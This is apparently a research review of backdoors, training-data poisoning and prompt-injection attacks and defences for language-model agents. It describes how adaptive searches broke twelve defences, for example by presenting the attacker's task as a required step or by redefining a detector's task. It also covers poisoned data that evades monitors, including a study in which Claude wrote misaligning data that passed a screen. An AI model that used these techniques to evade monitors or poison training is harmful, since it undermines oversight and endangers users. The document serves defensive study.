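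How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the functions can assign 0s and 1s in every possible way. For rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above t", it is 1. Any single number can get either answer, but of two numbers the smaller can't get 1 while the larger gets 0. If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

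$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defence therefore works if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than 1/VC.

The defender reaches this result by relearning the function. They take a random sample of inputs and the suspect function's answers to them, use these to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the function's actual answer. They repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, so the chance that it contains an input whose answer the attacker has changed is at most one in five.

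Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs, and a single prediction from clean answers is wrong at most 0.05% of the time (100/200,000). With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, each sample has only about 200 inputs and the guarantee becomes worthless.

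The prediction method in that proof takes far too long to run on large problems. But if an efficient program can learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can use that program instead, which makes the defence efficient too. A class can also be easy to defend without being efficiently learnable, as Christiano and colleagues showed with an artificial class of random functions.

Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is faster than learning. If all inputs are equally likely, each question in a tree halves the share of inputs that reach the next one, so the trigger for a backdoor that changes very few inputs is usually at the end of a long chain of questions. The defender only has to count the questions that the suspicious input passes through. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one ordinary input in a million passes through 30 or more questions.

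If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some classes of functions have no efficient defence against backdoors. One is the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size. An attacker can scramble such a circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. Even a defender who has the whole circuit and the trigger then does hardly better than guessing. Large neural networks can compute the same functions as these circuits, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which are also believed to be hard to learn.

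The positive results are consistent with Khaddaj's argument because they state the assumptions it requires. They assume that the backdoor is rare and that the attacker's method works for a random trigger. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so these guarantees don't directly cover their attacks.

### Training data that passes inspection

Two results from late 2026 concern developers of language models, who screen training data before using it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested one such screen at the AI company Anthropic. They told the company's model, Claude, to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers don't want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses, and Claude could practise against it.

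Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. An outside attacker might not get unlimited practice. But checking examples for harmful content relies on the assumption that harmful lessons come from text that looks harmful, which was not true of this data.

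*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that no check of individual examples could detect. Clarke and colleagues told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German, so anyone who tested the data this way would have called it harmless. They then added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names or none.

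Extra training alone didn't explain this, because training for just as long on the 5,000 lists had no effect. The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the number task with the name. The model can't tell which of the two goes with German and mostly attributes it to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simple statistical model of this process, the share of the behaviour that appears in conversation is

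$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the name, respectively. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues used a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%.

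Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in other settings. In a classifier for handwritten digits, adding clean images raised the share of triggered test digits that it misclassified as intended from 10% to 61%. In a language model trained on examples of cheating at tasks, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers to triggered prompts from 6.7% to 15.7%. The language models were small, and the researchers had built the poisoned data themselves. In one of the models, enough poisoned data also worked without clean data, which the formula doesn't explain.

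A developer therefore can't always judge one batch of training data without knowing what other data it will be mixed with. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates or tags, before combining data from different sources. They have not tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from all the examples in the German experiment, the effect disappeared in every version they tried.

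## Twelve language-model defences tested by attackers who knew them

Screening training data doesn't protect a language model from what it reads in use. Developers have built other defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and many developers reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve such defences in a paper published in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They got past all twelve, with a success rate above 90% for most.

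### Four kinds of attacker

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four put a separate filter around the model, and two rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents (language models that can use tools such as email or a calendar). The agent reads text that an attacker has tampered with, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, which several developers had used to test their defences.

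The new attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and improves them. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways:

- A gradient attack calculates which words to change. Such attacks are unreliable on text, and the researchers used one against only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training makes it more likely to write successful ones. This attacker also received a description of the defence's method.
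- In a search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model rewrites earlier attempts, and another model rates how close each one came. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Nobody told them whether a defence was running.

The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which an agent commits to a plan before reading untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the test scenarios.

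### Adding instructions to the prompt

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special symbols, so the model can tell it apart from the user's request and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both defences are based on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from the user's task. Many successful attacks instead presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so a reminder of the user's task helped little.

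AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search attack succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios on three of the four models tested. The 1% figure overstates how well Spotlighting works, because it comes from a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%.

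The third defence, RPO, adds text that its developers optimised to block known jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96%.

### Training on fixed attacks

Meta SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. To make a training example, its developers used a fixed template to insert a second request into the data attached to an ordinary request. They then trained the model to prefer an answer to the ordinary request over an answer to the inserted one. They reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo.

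The search attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. It succeeded in every scenario against Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Meta SecAlign was made, so the training prevented very little. The training did raise the median number of attempts the attacker needed from 14 to 37.

The other two defences in this group, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, did no better. StruQ also trains a model to separate instructions from data, and the reinforcement-learning attacker beat it every time, mostly by imitating the system's instructions. Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues compare these results to adversarial training on images, which worked only when developers optimised new attacks throughout training.

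Later work found weaknesses in Meta SecAlign that attackers can exploit without optimisation. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that simple attacks succeeded 1.44% of the time in one test but 45% on an unfamiliar set of documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested injections that lie dormant until the user sends a later, harmless message. Meta SecAlign blocked every immediate injection but followed 11.8% of the delayed ones. It was meant to learn to ignore instructions in untrusted data, which covers both kinds, but its training examples were only one turn long.

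### Filters and ordinary office text

Three of the four filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The table gives results from Nasr and colleagues for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the prompting defences and MELON for comparison. "Tasks completed" is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finished when nobody attacked it. The median counts only scenarios where the search succeeded.

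| Defence | Tasks completed (%) | Fixed attack succeeds (%) | Search attack succeeds (%) | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 |

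PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard hardly interfered with the agent's work, but it also did little to stop the attacks.

Filters face this trade-off because a malicious request can look like ordinary office text. Suppose a calendar entry says that company policy requires staff to delete a temporary file whenever a meeting moves. The agent should perhaps comply if a manager wrote it, but not if an outsider wrote it to destroy a document. A filter that receives only the words can't distinguish the two cases, so it either lets the attack through or blocks the manager. More examples of known attacks don't help. The developer would have to tell the filter who wrote the text and whether the user wants it followed, and its task would then no longer be to recognise malicious text.

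In the MELON paper's tests on AgentDojo, a filter of the same type raised false alarms on 62% of harmless tasks. An attacker can also use a filter's output to get past it, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors in 2017. In this study, the search attacker received the filter's confidence score after every attempt.

### Secrets that attackers did not need

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects injections with a second language model. The defender tells this model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the suspicious data. If the data contains a planted instruction, the model tends to follow it and fail to repeat the key. Liu and colleagues trained the model to be susceptible to planted instructions, using attacks optimised against it. They assumed an attacker who knows everything except the key, and reported almost no false alarms and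 at most 7% of injections missed.

Nasr and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning attacker to change the model's task, for example from judging the mood of a text to spotting spam. The attacker bypassed the detector every time, and the model did the new task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The successful text redefined the task instead of telling the model to drop it, and the detection model apparently did not treat this as a distraction.

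The defence also has a more basic flaw. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) points out that the detection model reads the secret key and the attacker's text in the same prompt. The attacker's text can therefore influence whether the model repeats the key, even though the attacker never learns it. This makes the key unlike a cryptographic key, to which Liu and colleagues had compared it, because a message can't change how a cipher uses its key.

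MELON, the other defence in this group, runs the agent twice. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *MELON* that a hijacked agent follows the attacker's instructions whatever the user asked for. The second run therefore replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the text. If the agent tries to use a tool in the same way in both runs, the system stops it. Across four fixed attacks on GPT-4o, MELON cut the attack success rate from 16% to 0.24%.

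Zhu and colleagues also proposed a version with n different neutral requests, and gave a guarantee for it:

$$P(\text{missed attack})\le e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

Here μ is the average similarity between the agent's actions in the real run and in the neutral runs during an attack, and θ is the similarity that triggers an alarm. With 100 neutral requests, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. But it holds only if μ is greater than θ, and the attacker can influence μ. If the planted text makes the agent misbehave only in the real run, μ drops below θ, and adding more neutral requests makes a missed attack more likely.

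The search attack found such texts by chance. It succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker did not know about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of its design. Of the attacks that Zhu and colleagues had seen evade MELON, 73% exploited a different gap. MELON checks only tool use, and in these cases the agent did the harm through its written reply, for example by recommending an expensive purchase.

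Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), who include one of DataSentinel's developers, tested DataSentinel and seven other defences in *PIArena*, and found that defences which did well on some tasks often failed on others. They consider defence especially hard when the attacker's task matches the user's. For example, if a user asks a question about a web page where an attacker has put a false answer, the attack is simply disinformation, and the page contains no foreign instruction to detect.

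### Results depend on who attacks

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed all eight agent defences they tested, with attack success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025). The failure of the twelve defences was therefore not due to an unlucky selection.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li let language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time with 15 rounds. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker couldn't wear it down gradually. But repetition alone could explain much of the rise. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of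 the time, even if the attacker learned nothing. The result is still a good reason not to judge a defence by first attempts alone.

Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. The defending models also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower overall failure rate than GPT-5.4 (8.3% against 11.1%), but in one scenario it failed 60% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

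Results for Meta SecAlign also vary widely with the choice of attacker. *PISmith* (2026) tested a smaller version of the model on 13 benchmarks. Three search attacks succeeded 11% to 21% of the time on average, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 87% of the time with a single attempt and always within ten. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 12.5% on one model trained by the Meta SecAlign method and 5.0% on another. However, the same attacks averaged only about 32% and 14% on the undefended models, which suggests that they were weak. If most attempts fail even on an undefended model, a low success rate on the defended model is little evidence that the defence works.

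### A reply from the developers of Meta SecAlign

Researchers at Berkeley who had worked on StruQ and Meta SecAlign accepted that adaptive attacks had broken Meta SecAlign, and tried to repair the method. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer a tampered prompt as the original model would have answered a clean one, giving it feedback on each word or part of a word. The PISmith attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against this model, compared with 94.0% against a model trained by the Meta SecAlign method.

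This apparent tenfold improvement depended on the attack. When the same group later tried the search attack from the twelve-defence study on Meta SecAlign, the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *SecPO*). The group, which for this paper included one member of the twelve-defence team, blames the failure on the weak attacks in Meta SecAlign's training data and the loss function its developers used.

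To fix the first problem, they ran a search attack during training, with 240 attempts at each example, and trained the model on the strongest injection found. For the second, they changed one part of the loss, which can be written as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(M-M_0)\big)$$

Here M measures how much more likely the model in training is to answer the user than the attacker. It is the log-probability of the answer to the user minus that of the answer to the attacker, given a prompt that contains the injection. M₀ is the same difference for the original, undefended model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The old loss also used the prompt with the injection to compute M₀, but the new loss uses the same prompt without the injection.

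Suppose the original model gives the attacker's answer a log-probability 20 units higher than the user's when the injection is present, and 20 units lower when it is absent. Partway through training, the model being trained gives both answers the same probability. The old loss counts this as a gain of 20 over the original model, so the example has a weight of only 0.12 in further training, even though the attacker's answer is still as likely as the user's. Under the new loss, the model is still 20 units short of the original model's margin without the injection, so the weight is 0.88.

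On the AgentDojo scenarios from the twelve-defence study, the search attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against the new model, compared with 78.8% for the Meta SecAlign method on the same base model and 81.3% with no defence. The new model completed as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one. In a separate test on short instructions, the stronger training attacks reduced the search attack's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%.

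This is the best evidence so far that training can work if developers learn from successful attacks. The tests used three kinds of attack that were absent from training, although two of them, like the training attacks, were searches guided by language models. Nobody has yet repeated the human contest on the new model, and the model needs untrusted text to be labelled. Chen and colleagues say they do not consider prompt injection solved. The attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own, which is also how attackers had beaten Prompt Sandwiching. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

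### How much effort to allow an attacker

Nasr and colleagues conclude that neither a small static test nor a failed automated attack shows that a defence is safe, and they recommend testing with human attackers as well. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one run of a program, but the best participant among those who tried all 29 also beat the search, succeeding in 75%. The researchers also distrust automatic scoring, and they checked the successful attacks by hand because their own attacker once raised its score against StruQ just by repeating a word many times.

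Their standard lets an attacker spend almost unlimited effort, which is its most debatable part. Few real attackers would do so, and a defence that makes attacks harder can be worth having. This objection matters little for these twelve defences, because the search usually needed fewer than 100 attempts. Attacks are also becoming easier to mount. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running up to 800 attempts in all 80 scenarios at under $200, and *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised attack algorithms which beat Meta SecAlign every time.

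Assuming that attackers get feedback is more generous to them than assuming that they put in the effort. The search attacker saw the agent's response after each attempt, whereas someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what a stranger's agent did with it. The measured rates are therefore too pessimistic for a company with a private system, but less so for a public product or a free filter.

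Cost per successful attack may be a better measure for defences that are partly effective. Chen and colleagues' model raised the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90, counting only successful searches. That increase might deter a prankster, but not a thief who expects to empty a bank account.

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, and call filters a useful but limited part of a larger defence. Their data support this only in part. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attacks, which is useful to an operator who can tolerate fewer completed tasks. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks never succeeded even without a filter, yet adding PIGuard reduced the share of tasks completed from 72% to 54%.

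The human contest gives a rough idea of how the defences fare against people who don't know about them. With MELON, the share of submissions that fooled one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With the Protect AI filter, the share that fooled a version of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to fool, but the contest rewarded people for resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked, which can inflate such rates.

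## Protecting AI agents from instructions hidden in data

Developers have two main ways to protect AI agents from prompt injections. They can train the model on a wider range of attacks and hope that it also resists new ones, or they can build the agent so that an injection can do little even when the model follows it. The first approach tries to improve the kind of training that failed in the twelve-defence study. The second needs no examples of attacks, but somebody has to specify what the agent may do.

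### How an attack generator learns

People write injections too slowly to fill a training set, so developers train a second language model to write them. He and colleagues, who built PIPETTE, first studied two existing generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning:

1. The generator receives a harmful goal, such as sending the user's files to a stranger, and writes a group of candidate injections.
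2. The developer plants each candidate in data that the agent reads while doing an ordinary task.
3. A candidate scores r = 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and r = 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the generator more likely to write candidates that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write the others.

The size of each adjustment depends on the candidate's "advantage",

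$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average score in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 candidates succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7. If three of the four tell the agent that the user's task is already finished and the fourth tries something new, all four count equally. The familiar trick therefore gets three times as much reinforcement as the new one, and it will be even more common in the next group. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse".

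The developer saves every injection that worked at any point in the run and trains the agent on the collection.

### A bigger collection and a weaker defence

He and colleagues used the generators to attack two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. They then trained each model in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model received a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. With imitation, it learned to repeat what the original model had done when the data was clean.

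The test used 40 pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks absent from training. One was a static attack that imitates chat formatting, and the other two were searches that rewrite an injection up to about 250 times. The last two columns of the table show how often the most successful of the three attacks worked.

| Model | Generator | Training tasks broken (%) | Injections collected | Attack success after reinforcement learning (%) | Attack success after imitation (%) |
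|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39 | 4,282 | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75 | 7,132 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.54 | 8,299 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18 | 1,671 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32 | 1,783 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.07 | 2,112 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks produced a much weaker agent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, converts the percentages to 19 hijacked tasks for the PISmith-trained agent and 11 for the RL-Hammer-trained one. The other three comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith, so the evidence against PISmith's attacks comes mostly from the Qwen3-4B result.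 PIPETTE's generator broke the most training tasks, and training on its attacks also produced the strongest agents in all four settings. Success rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful attacks will be for training, though a high rate is not harmful in itself.

Imitation made the agents less useful, which may explain some of its advantage over reinforcement learning in this table, because an agent that gives up on most tasks is harder to hijack. After imitation training on the two older collections, Llama-3.1-8B finished only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

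### Telling techniques apart

The two older generators already encouraged variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding injections whose text differed, but the generator earned the reward by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant sentences. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, but does so less once its attacks start to work.

Wording is a poor measure of how much two injections differ, because most of the words in an injection concern the particular task. Suppose one injection says the calendar search is complete and asks for a bank transfer, while another says the file has been found and asks the agent to email a report. They share few words, but both are meant to make the agent believe the user's task is over. An agent trained on thousands of such variations could learn to resist only that one trick.

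PIPETTE therefore builds a dictionary of techniques:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists.
3. A method called sparse dictionary learning looks for 32 basic techniques, chosen so that a mixture of a few of them comes close to any of the descriptions.
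4. For a new injection, the system finds the five techniques that match it best. A further language model rates how fully they explain the injection, which gives a score E from 0 to 1.

The generator then earns an extra reward for novelty,

$$r_{\text{new}}=s\,(1-E)$$

where s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A successful injection that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing extra, and one with E = 0.25 earns 0.75. Failed attacks earn nothing, so the generator can't profit from writing strange but useless text. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary with the new techniques and keeps the old ones, which stops the generator from cycling back to an earlier trick.

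He et al. also used the score to test their explanation. They built a dictionary from each generator's attacks and measured how well each dictionary explained the unseen chat-imitating attack on Qwen3-4B. The score for RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the idea that the older generators ran out of new techniques. However, PIPETTE's generator had been rewarded using the same kind of score, and nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement.

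### What the trained agents withstood

PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest data contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. It also receives feedback on individual words. Since the developers know which text is the injection, they can calculate how likely each word of the agent's output would be with a hint to ignore the injection and with a hint to obey it. Training favours words that are more likely with the first hint. A single score for the whole task can't give such guidance, because an agent that gives up gets the same score as one that obeys the attacker. With this training, Qwen3-4B finished 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

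He and colleagues ran the two searches against complete PIPETTE agents built on three models. After the training, the stronger search's success rate on the 40 tasks fell from 17.5% to 2.5% with Llama-3.1-8B, from 70% to 5% with Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% with GPT-OSS-20B. The weaker search succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time after the training. Against SecOPD, the earlier defence from Berkeley, the stronger search succeeded on 30% of the tasks with Qwen3.6-27B.

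These are large improvements, but each task counts for 2.5 points, and the attackers were fairly weak. The model that rewrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. The search in the twelve-defence study used a much stronger model and up to 800 attempts. On the other hand, He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, so a random selection would probably have given lower rates.

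PIPETTE also runs only one round of attack and training. Its generator never attacks the finished agent, so it can't find weaknesses that the training introduced or failed to remove. Each new attacker found such weaknesses in the Go program after it was retrained.

### Whether variety is the explanation

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava also found that attack generators produce less varied attacks as they improve. Tava trained a language model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it only for success, while the defending model trained against it. In three runs, the average distance between attacks with the same goal fell to 61–63% of its starting level, and the success rate against a fixed copy of the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell. Tava measured variety by text similarity, so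 the attacks became more alike even by the kind of measure that He and colleagues consider too easy to satisfy.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, used a published list of 34 techniques to count how many appeared in prompt injections. Their program, AutoPI, goes through the list and writes injections of every kind. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many AgentDojo scenarios as AutoPI but used only 21 of the techniques, compared with AutoPI's 31. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. AutoPI also traded variety for success when its designers changed its strategy. With the same number of attempts, it broke 67% of scenarios using 20 techniques when it refined one good attack, and 43% using 31 techniques when it worked through the list. The count favours AutoPI somewhat, because the list used to count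 techniques also guides its attacks. On a measure of text similarity that ignores the list, AutoPI's injections were the more varied only on scenarios where a standard attack failed.

Neither study compared training an agent on the varied attacks with training it on the narrow ones. The most direct evidence outside PIPETTE comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which uses a similar reward for novelty. Damianakis and Psounis report that adding generated attacks that clustered around two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. The narrowing is well supported, but the evidence for its effect on the defence comes from a few small experiments. He and colleagues say they haven't shown that the narrowing is the only cause, since the collections also differed in size.

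### What the large laboratories do

OpenAI uses the same general method on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that trains alongside the models it attacks. The attacker can change one thing the defending agent reads, such as a search result, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward for a valid hijacking, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.

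In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI added defenders with different strengths so that one trick wouldn't work on all of them. In an experiment with nine defenders, an attack that beat one didn't always work on the other eight. The attacker also moved beyond crudely telling the defender to ignore earlier instructions. In one later attack, it wrote a search result that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender continued the text as if it had written it itself.

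After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded in scenarios from a public contest. But GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often. Injections that people had written for the contest never worked, but these were replays of old attacks. In the hardest tests, which used attacks, datasets or whole areas of work left out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from more than 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

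Google DeepMind rewards its attack generator for new techniques rather than new wordings, according to Damianakis and Psounis. They also cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, faking the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so it evidently failed to find this weakness.

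Damianakis and Psounis recount from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat. More varied wording in the tool results would not have fixed this, because the training data did not cover pasted text.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL takes the second approach. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. The agent uses two language models. A planner can decide which tools to use but never reads untrusted text, and a reader handles untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to send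 Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The planner sees only the request. It writes a short program: open the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and email it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the tools.
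3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the notes to the reader, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The planner never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each use of a tool, a permission rule, or "policy", examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or blocks the action.

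If an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the model that reads the notes can't send anything.

The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The plan would stay the same, but the document would go to the attacker. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, and Willison acknowledges that his original design had this flaw. In CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes. A policy can block sending a private document to anyone who isn't on the document's list of permitted readers, or require the user's approval first.

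If the attacker changes the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, the same policy won't block this, and Bob receives the wrong file. CaMeL limits what an injection can do, but the injection can still affect the result within those limits.

CaMeL uses information that the filters in the twelve-defence study lacked, where the text came from and what the user asked for, so it never has to recognise malicious text.

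### What it costs

He et al. ran CaMeL and PIPETTE on the same two small models. The table's values are percentages, and the last two columns are averages over five static attacks.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 61.9 | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | CaMeL | 57.7 | 37.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 65.0 | 57.9 | 0.5 |
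| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 40.2 | 33.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CaMeL | 41.2 | 28.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.2 | 39.1 | 0.4 |

PIPETTE does better in almost every column, but the comparison used fixed attacks, which favour a trained defence. He et al. didn't run the two searches against CaMeL. Rewriting an injection should help an attacker much less against CaMeL, since its planner never reads the injection.

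CaMeL's main practical weakness is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, the planner can't select the right tools because it has no access to the list. If the list could determine which tools the agent uses, an attacker could control that selection by putting instructions in the email.

The second model also adds delay and expense. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, say the design roughly doubles the number of calls to language models. They estimate from the response times of GPT-4, an older model, that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo for the original system. That figure and the table's come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the defence lowers the completion rate.

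### Attacks that get around the plan

CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so if someone tricks a user into pasting a malicious request, the planner may plan to carry it out. CaMeL also doesn't check the agent's replies to the user. A summary of a document could repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, and the user might follow it.

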